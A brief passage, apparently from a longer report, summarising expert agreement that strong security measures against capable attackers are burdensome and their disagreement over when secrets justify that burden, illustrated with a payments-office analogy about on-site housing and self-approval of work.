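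The experts consulted largely agreed that strong measures were necessary against the most capable attackers and that these measures were burdensome. They disagreed about when the secrets are valuable enough to justify the burden. An ordinary payments office would have no reason to house its clerks on site, but it could easily stop them from approving their own assistants' work.
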